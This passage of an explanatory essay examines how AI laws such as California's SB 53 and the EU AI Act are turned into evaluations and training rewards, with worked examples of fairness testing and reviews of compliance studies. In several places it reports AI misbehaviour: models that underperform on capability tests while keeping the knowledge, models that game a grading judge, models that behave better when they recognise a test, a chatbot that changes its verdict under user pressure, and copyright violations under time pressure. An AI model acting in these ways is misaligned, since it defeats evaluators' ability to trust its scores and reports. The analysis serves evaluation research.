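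These numbers set how large a harm must be. A cyberattack that disables a hospital and kills 30 patients would not qualify unless more than 20 other people were seriously injured or the property losses were enormous. If 60 teenagers killed themselves after conversations with one chatbot, each death would normally be a separate incident, and none would happen in one of the listed ways. Companion chatbot laws address those deaths.

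The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A 1-in-100 chance of killing 60 people (0.6 expected deaths) might qualify, and so might a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million (10 expected deaths). A developer also cannot observe these deaths in a test. It has to measure something else, such as how much a model helps biology students plan a laboratory procedure, and judge what score would signal danger. It records that judgment in its framework.

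### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose developer A's published framework promises that two outside teams will test whether each new model helps people make biological weapons, and that A will not release a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. Developer B's framework promises to "conduct appropriate testing and apply proportionate safeguards". Both then release a model after one hurried internal test. A has broken its framework and can be fined, while B can argue that its test was appropriate. A faces the greater legal risk because its promise was more specific.

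An early dispute under SB 53 concerned unclear wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against models at that level acting contrary to their developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and no penalty appears to have followed.

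Even if OpenAI described its intention accurately, excusing developers for ambiguity would give them all a reason to write ambiguously. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but when the state seeks a penalty, they tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies when the state enforces a document the defendant wrote.

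A company can also weaken its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this means it could drop a testing requirement, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later.

Defenders of the method can point first to the required contents. A framework that describes no thresholds probably doesn't comply, so B's one sentence would fail. This requirement limits vagueness only a little, because "we set thresholds through expert judgment" does describe an approach to thresholds.

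Publicity adds some pressure, because once every large developer has to publish its framework, journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them, and B's will look thin beside A's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also protects whistleblowers, which matters because outsiders rarely know whether a company ran the tests it promised. But publicity can also hurt A, since a headline that A broke its safety rules does more damage than one that B's rules are vague.

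Independent audits should help more, provided the auditors can criticise the framework. An auditor can check A's promise by asking for the two teams' reports. B's promise of "appropriate testing" gives an auditor no standard to check the evidence against, so an auditor who checks only compliance may have to pass B. If auditors could also list the clauses they were unable to test, a developer with a vague framework would be embarrassed by the report. New York City's hiring audits suggest caution, since some employers there paid for an audit and then did not post it. Illinois will get less from its audits if developers can keep the results private or seek out a lenient auditor.

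The ban on misleading statements can reach a company that claims more in its publicity than in its framework. If B's chief executive tells investors that outside experts test every model, and they did not test this one, B may have broken SB 53 whatever its framework contains. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can also avoid breaking this ban by keeping all its claims modest, but that makes its advertising less effective.

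The size of the fine weakens all these replies. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company that could face it. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for breaking its high-risk duties. A company that expected to earn $2 million a day from a new model would lose more by delaying it for a day than by paying the California maximum once.

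### What engineers can take from each method

A developer can use a list of conduct for both training and evaluation. It can turn Colorado's six behaviours into scored conversations, train the chatbot to do better on them, and keep a separate set of scenarios for the final check, though it still has to choose the pass mark. Small operators can use the same scenarios without employing a policy team.

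A developer that writes its test, metric and threshold into its framework creates a testable requirement for itself, and the attorney general and the courts can judge whether it has complied. A framework that promises only "appropriate testing" gives neither engineers nor the state a specific standard. Disclosures under the federal purchasing memo, M-26-04, have the same weakness, since a vendor can supply the minimum documents without promising how its model will behave.

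Even a precise framework contains some measures that developers should not train against. If a company trains a model to score badly on a test of weapons knowledge, the model may learn to give poor answers to questions that look like the test while keeping the knowledge. The company would then stay under its own threshold but lose its best warning that the model is dangerous. Safeguards are a better training target. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, measure how often it refuses, and keep the capability test out of training as a check on what the model could do if the refusals failed.

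## Turning legal text into training targets and evaluations

Few AI laws come with a test, so a developer that wants to know whether its model complies usually has to write one. Its engineers extract the duties from the text, write a grading guide and build test cases. They choose judges, measure how often the judges agree, and set a pass mark and a sample size. Then they train the model and retest it on new cases. At each step they decide something the legislature left open.

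### One clause and seven decisions

An invented clause might read, "An assistant for public benefits shall treat applicants fairly." The assistant is a chatbot that tells people which housing and income benefits they can claim. It doesn't decide claims, so the engineer tests its advice. The engineer reads "applicants" to include anyone who asks the chatbot for advice, not only people who have filed a claim, because someone who gets bad advice may never file one.

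For "fairly", the engineer looks at sex and adopts what Ramadan and colleagues call individual fairness, which means that two people who differ only in a protected trait should get the same result. Paired prompts can test this. One reads, "I'm a single mother of two and I lost my warehouse job in March. Can I get help with the rent?" The other only replaces "mother" with "father". The engineer writes 400 pairs with different incomes, families and benefits, but leaves out maternity grants because an applicant's sex properly changes the answer there.

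The grading guide gives each answer up to ten points: four for naming the right benefits, and two each for the filing deadline, the documents needed and how to challenge a refusal. The legislature did not make any of the choices in this table.

| Question | The engineer's choice | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is an applicant? | Anyone who asks about a benefit | Only people who have filed a claim |
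| Which trait matters? | Sex | Ethnicity, disability, limited English |
| What does "fairly" mean? | Equally good answers to the same question | Equal success in claiming, or a proper chance to appeal |
| What makes an answer good? | Accuracy and completeness | Plain language, courtesy |
| Who judges? | A language model checked against caseworkers | Former applicants, or lawyers |
| How large a gap is acceptable? | A quarter of a point on average | None |
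| Who bears the doubt? | The vendor | Whoever alleges unfairness |

Paired prompts take little effort to write and isolate the effect of one word, but they miss unfairness tied to anything the pairs don't vary. For example, a test that only swaps "mother" for "father" won't detect that an assistant gives worse answers to messages in broken English, because the answers are worse for both parents.

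### Judges who disagree

Two caseworkers mark 200 of the answers on whether they explain well enough how to challenge a refusal. Each passes 180, and they agree on 176, or 88%. That sounds high, but two judges who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the two-judge relative of the measure used in the Tongji study, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

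The two caseworkers agreed on only 8 of the 32 answers that at least one of them failed. The engineer should resolve this disagreement before having a model imitate their grading. The engineer should also replace "mother" and "father" with "parent" in the text the model judge grades. Otherwise, the gap between results for mothers and fathers might come from the judge rather than the assistant.

Models also disagree about fairness. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models into rules, and had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was more than 85% for a rule on equality, fair treatment and protection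 against discrimination, which is about as close to the benefits clause as a general rule could be.

Telling the judges how to read a rule, for example narrowly or by its purpose, generally reduced disagreement, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Rewriting the rules reduced it more. The researchers had a small model redraft five ambiguous rules and kept versions on which twelve styles of legal interpretation, all simulated by one model, mostly agreed. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The redraft required only that responses not "promote or condone" them, and entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

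Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a chatbot that summarised the history of the slave trade without condemning it might break the first rule and would comply with the second. The Chinese regulator similarly turned core socialist values into a list of prohibited content.

The same would probably happen to the benefits clause. "The assistant shall not give a less complete answer because of an applicant's sex" is much easier to judge than "shall treat applicants fairly", but an assistant that gave everybody equally bad advice would comply with it. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a redraft matches the rulemaker's intent. An engineer who redrafts a statute to make judges agree can't guarantee this either, and has no authority to amend the statute.

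### Tolerance and sample size

For each pair, the engineer subtracts the mother's score from the father's. Suppose the average gap over 400 pairs is 0.12 points in the fathers' favour, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval is

0.12 ± 1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √400, or −0.03 to 0.27.

The interval includes zero, so the test has not detected any bias, but it also extends past the tolerance of 0.25. The assistant fails because the engineer required the vendor to show that any bias is within the tolerance, as the EU's draft bias standard apparently does.

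With 1,600 pairs and the same average gap, the interval shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.19. The assistant passes because the whole interval is below the tolerance, but the interval also excludes zero, so the engineer now has good evidence that the assistant favours fathers. A lawyer for a rejected mother would find the second report much more useful than the first. By setting the tolerance at 0.25, the engineer decided that "fairly" permits a small, measured bias, which is a question for the legislature.

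The average also doesn't show which omissions cause the gap. If the assistant left out the filing deadline six more times in every hundred for mothers than for fathers, and treated them equally otherwise, the gap would be 0.12 points. The gap would be the same if it left out the required documents, rather than the deadline, at those rates. But a family that misses a deadline may lose its benefit, and a missing document usually means only a second visit. A separate limit on omitted deadlines would catch the first problem.

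The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Sixteen rewordings of each of 100 situations make 1,600 pairs, but they contain much less information than 1,600 different situations would, so the true interval is wider.

### COMPL-AI and the whole of the AI Act

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) followed these steps for language models under the whole EU AI Act. They collected the duties that might apply to such a model, grouped them under principles listed in Recital 27, translated each duty into a property that researchers already knew how to study, and attached existing benchmarks to that property.

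The researchers used two benchmarks for fairness. One measures how much a model's judgment of people's income depends on their sex, and the other measures whether its recommendations change with a user's protected traits. Neither covers hiring or benefits decisions, which are among the uses that Article 10 regulates, but the researchers had to choose from the tests that existed.

COMPL-AI tested 12 models on up to 23 benchmarks each, and fairness was among the weakest areas. Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 for Qwen1.5-72B to 0.63 for Llama 2-70B, on a scale where 1 is best. The paper then averaged each model's fairness score with its score for avoiding stereotyped answers, weighting them equally because the EU AI Act does not rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.86 on stereotypes and 0.50 on fairness, while Yi-34B scored 0.74 and 0.62, so both averaged 0.68. The separate scores should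 still matter to a bank choosing between the two models for loan applications.

The method could not properly assess some requirements. The researchers found no adequate test of whether a model can explain its outputs. Every model got a perfect mark for protecting personal data, because the test could not find memorised data without knowledge of the training set. The researchers did not use the scores to judge compliance, since no standard set a pass mark. They still concluded that none of the models complied, because developers disclosed too little about the models' training.

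COMPL-AI runs the model it assesses, but most other tools for checking compliance with the Act do not. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 public tools, including COMPL-AI. Ten help users work out whether a system is prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five cover any given duty in Articles 9 to 15, such as the one on biased data. Eight of the tools are questionnaires. The researchers ran six invented scenarios through each questionnaire and found uncertain or conditional wording in about 65% of the sentences in the average report. Of the sentences containing words such as "must" or "should", 76% did not tell the user what to do. Some of the hedging is appropriate because a questionnaire cannot capture all the facts, but a company could finish one with a reassuring label and no evidence about its system.

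### Training on statutes

Once a test exists, the engineer can train against it. A natural reward for a pair of answers is their average score minus a penalty for the gap,

reward = (m + f) ÷ 2 − λ × |m − f|,

where m and f are the scores of the mother's and father's answers and λ sets the price of inequality. If the father's answer scores 9 and the mother's 7, then with λ = 1 the reward is 6. If the model makes the father's answer worse, so that both score 7, the reward rises to 7. With any λ above one half, training rewards the model for levelling down. At 0.25 the original pair earns 7.5, so the model loses by making the father's answer worse, and it gains three times as much from improving the mother's answer as from improving the father's. Few legislators would think of λ as a policy question, but it decides whether fathers lose by the law.

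The engineer must also keep some kinds of cases out of training, as well as some individual cases. A model trained on "mother" and "father" might handle those words perfectly and still favour men when only a first name indicates the applicant's sex. Retesting on names, and on benefits left out of training, would reveal this.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on cases based on the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They split each law into clauses and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write one prohibited and one permitted case for each clause, which gave 1,684 cases on the AI Act and 1,012 on the GDPR. They used half of the cases to train Qwen3-8B, first on DeepSeek's worked reasoning and then with a reward for each correct verdict. On the other half, where guessing would get 50%, its accuracy rose from 56% to 67% for the AI Act and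 from 65% to 77% for the GDPR.

These gains are real but hard to interpret. Because the researchers split the cases at random, a prohibited case could be in the training set and its permitted counterpart in the test set. When DeepSeek judged the AI Act cases it had written, it matched its own labels only 59% of the time, so either the cases are very hard without seeing the clause or many labels are doubtful. On the chapter about prohibited practices, the trained model reached only 54%, up from 51%. Three doctoral students checked 50 cases from each law and rated them highly for consistency with that law, but no court or regulator had decided any of them.

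Hu and colleagues used two verdicts, prohibited and permitted. *Context Reasoner* (2025), an earlier project on the same two laws, included a third, that the law does not apply. An engineer needs that third verdict for the benefits clause, because the clause won't apply to many of the questions people ask the assistant, such as those about the weather.

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) put the law in the prompt instead of training a model on it. They sorted 1,000 hostile requests into five themes, such as fraud and discrimination. A model first answered a request, then criticised its answer in light of hand-picked articles of the French penal code and rewrote it. With GPT-5 as judge, the share of answers rated harmful fell from 62% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 81% to 22% for the weaker Mistral 7B. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 94% of Mistral's original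 answers harmful, 13 points more than GPT-5 did.

The results cannot be attributed to the statute alone, because the rewriting instruction also told the model to remove anything harmful or unethical, even from fiction, which goes well beyond the penal code. One article punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their profession, and a chatbot has no profession. The researchers in effect asked what would be criminal if a person did it, which is a sensible question but a different one from what the code covers.

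Three other projects show what models learn when a reward captures only part of the law. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), a small model rewarded only for predicting the correct final order improved its score from 4.02 to 4.31. Basing the reward on a detailed guide to the legal issues brought the score to 4.77, but training took 42 hours instead of 19. *LexReward* (2026) found that rewarding the final answer improved the answer but left the reasoning largely unchanged, while the legal basis the model gave for its conclusion stagnated or got worse. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) added a reward for citing authentic statutes. Conventional training earned more of that reward than a method that scheduled the reward differently, but did worse on the underlying legal task.

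The benefits assistant could go wrong in the same way. If the model judge gives two points whenever an answer contains a date, the assistant may learn to supply dates, including wrong ones. The engineer would see the score rise and might report the improvement to the regulator in good faith. The best protection is to have caseworkers mark a fresh sample after training, without seeing the model judge's scores.

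### The same model under pressure

A score describes how the model behaved on the test's prompts. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) measured how much a change of prompt matters. The researchers gave 11 models ordinary commercial jobs, such as choosing the main photograph for a website, and a folder mixing free images from the US National Park Service with similar-looking stock photographs. Only the file information showed which images were under copyright. The researchers phrased each request in four ways: neutrally, with a reminder to respect copyright, with time pressure, and with time pressure plus an assurance that licences did not matter.

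The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the model chose at least one restricted image. Under the neutral wording, models and untrained people had similar rates. When the researchers told both to respect intellectual property, the models broke the rule substantially more often than the people. Among models that anyone can download, violations rose with certain user preferences and with time pressure. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), which reviews tests of this kind, notes that telling an agent to obey the law improves its compliance in some cases.

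Hui and colleagues could label each image yes or no because they excluded situations in which someone might plausibly claim fair use, the exception that American courts decide by weighing several factors. Their test therefore leaves out the part of copyright law that most resembles a value term such as "fairly".

A busy caseworker in the benefits office might type "short answer, skip the legal stuff". If the assistant then leaves out the instructions for challenging a refusal, a test that uses only patient, polite prompts will miss this failure. The engineer can add hurried and dismissive versions of each pair, but cannot think of every version. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that models can recognise when someone is testing their safety, so a model may behave better in the test than in the benefits office.

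### A judge with another reading

The engineer took "fairly" to mean equally good answers for both sexes. A judge might read it as requiring fair procedure, which is what American lawyers often mean by fairness in welfare cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. An assistant that told people "you do not qualify" and never mentioned appeals would lose two points on every answer, but the gap between the sexes would still be zero. The vendor could therefore lose in court even with 1,600 pairs and a narrow interval.

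The test would still help the vendor under a law that requires reasonable care, as Colorado's 2024 law did, because it is evidence of effort. Under a clause that simply requires fairness, it shows only that the vendor met its own definition of fairness. The vendor can reduce the risk by showing the grading guide to the agency that enforces the law, although an agency's informal approval does not usually bind a court.

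### Better interpreters and vaguer laws

These problems all come from turning an open-ended word into a number. One alternative is to keep the word and build models that interpret it well. Kolt and colleagues provide much of the argument for this approach, though they do not argue that precise drafting is unnecessary. They propose that AI systems should follow the content of law and borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, and that developers should model the systems' design on legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They observe that developers explain a principle like "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, whereas courts refine such words through thousands of disputes.

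Using a model to interpret vague clauses could also save money. In the earlier example based on Kaplow's theory, the precise rule became cheaper overall after 190 companies, because each would otherwise pay a lawyer $10,000 to interpret the vague clause. If a model gives an equally good opinion for the $50 it costs to look up the rule, the vague clause stays cheaper however many companies there are. A good interpreter would also be harder to game than a formula, since it would not count giving everyone bad advice as treating people fairly.

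The saving depends on the opinion being right. If one company in ten gets a wrong opinion that costs it $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 per company, and the precise rule becomes cheaper again after 95 companies. The studies of disagreement suggest that errors would be common, but He and colleagues used open models that are now well behind the best. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered a prompt that GPT-4o had got wrong. They also saw a chatbot change its classification of a system from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, which is a flaw in a legal adviser. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that existing techniques help with narrow tasks but not with words like "reasonableness", which require a judge to exercise discretion and justify the result. They analysed what judges do and did not test models, so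 their paper is weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

A stronger objection would remain however much the models improved. Interpretation can recover what a legislature decided, but as Hart argued, legislatures have often decided nothing about the case at hand. If nobody considered whether a gap of 0.12 points is fair, even a model that reads the law perfectly will not find the answer in the statute. It has to supply one, so whoever trained and instructed the model makes the choice. Kolt and colleagues themselves list such choices, including which country's law to apply, which method of interpretation to use and how much certainty of compliance to demand. A company could also try several models and rely on the one that approved its product.

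A regulator could prevent that by naming one model, publishing its instructions and letting companies submit cases before they release a product. "Fairly" would then be close to a rule in Kaplow's sense, because companies could learn its content before they acted. They could also train against the official answers. But the published instructions would have the effect of detailed regulations, so the regulator should put them out for comment like any other rule. It would also have to keep old versions of the model running, since a new version might reverse an answer that companies had relied on.
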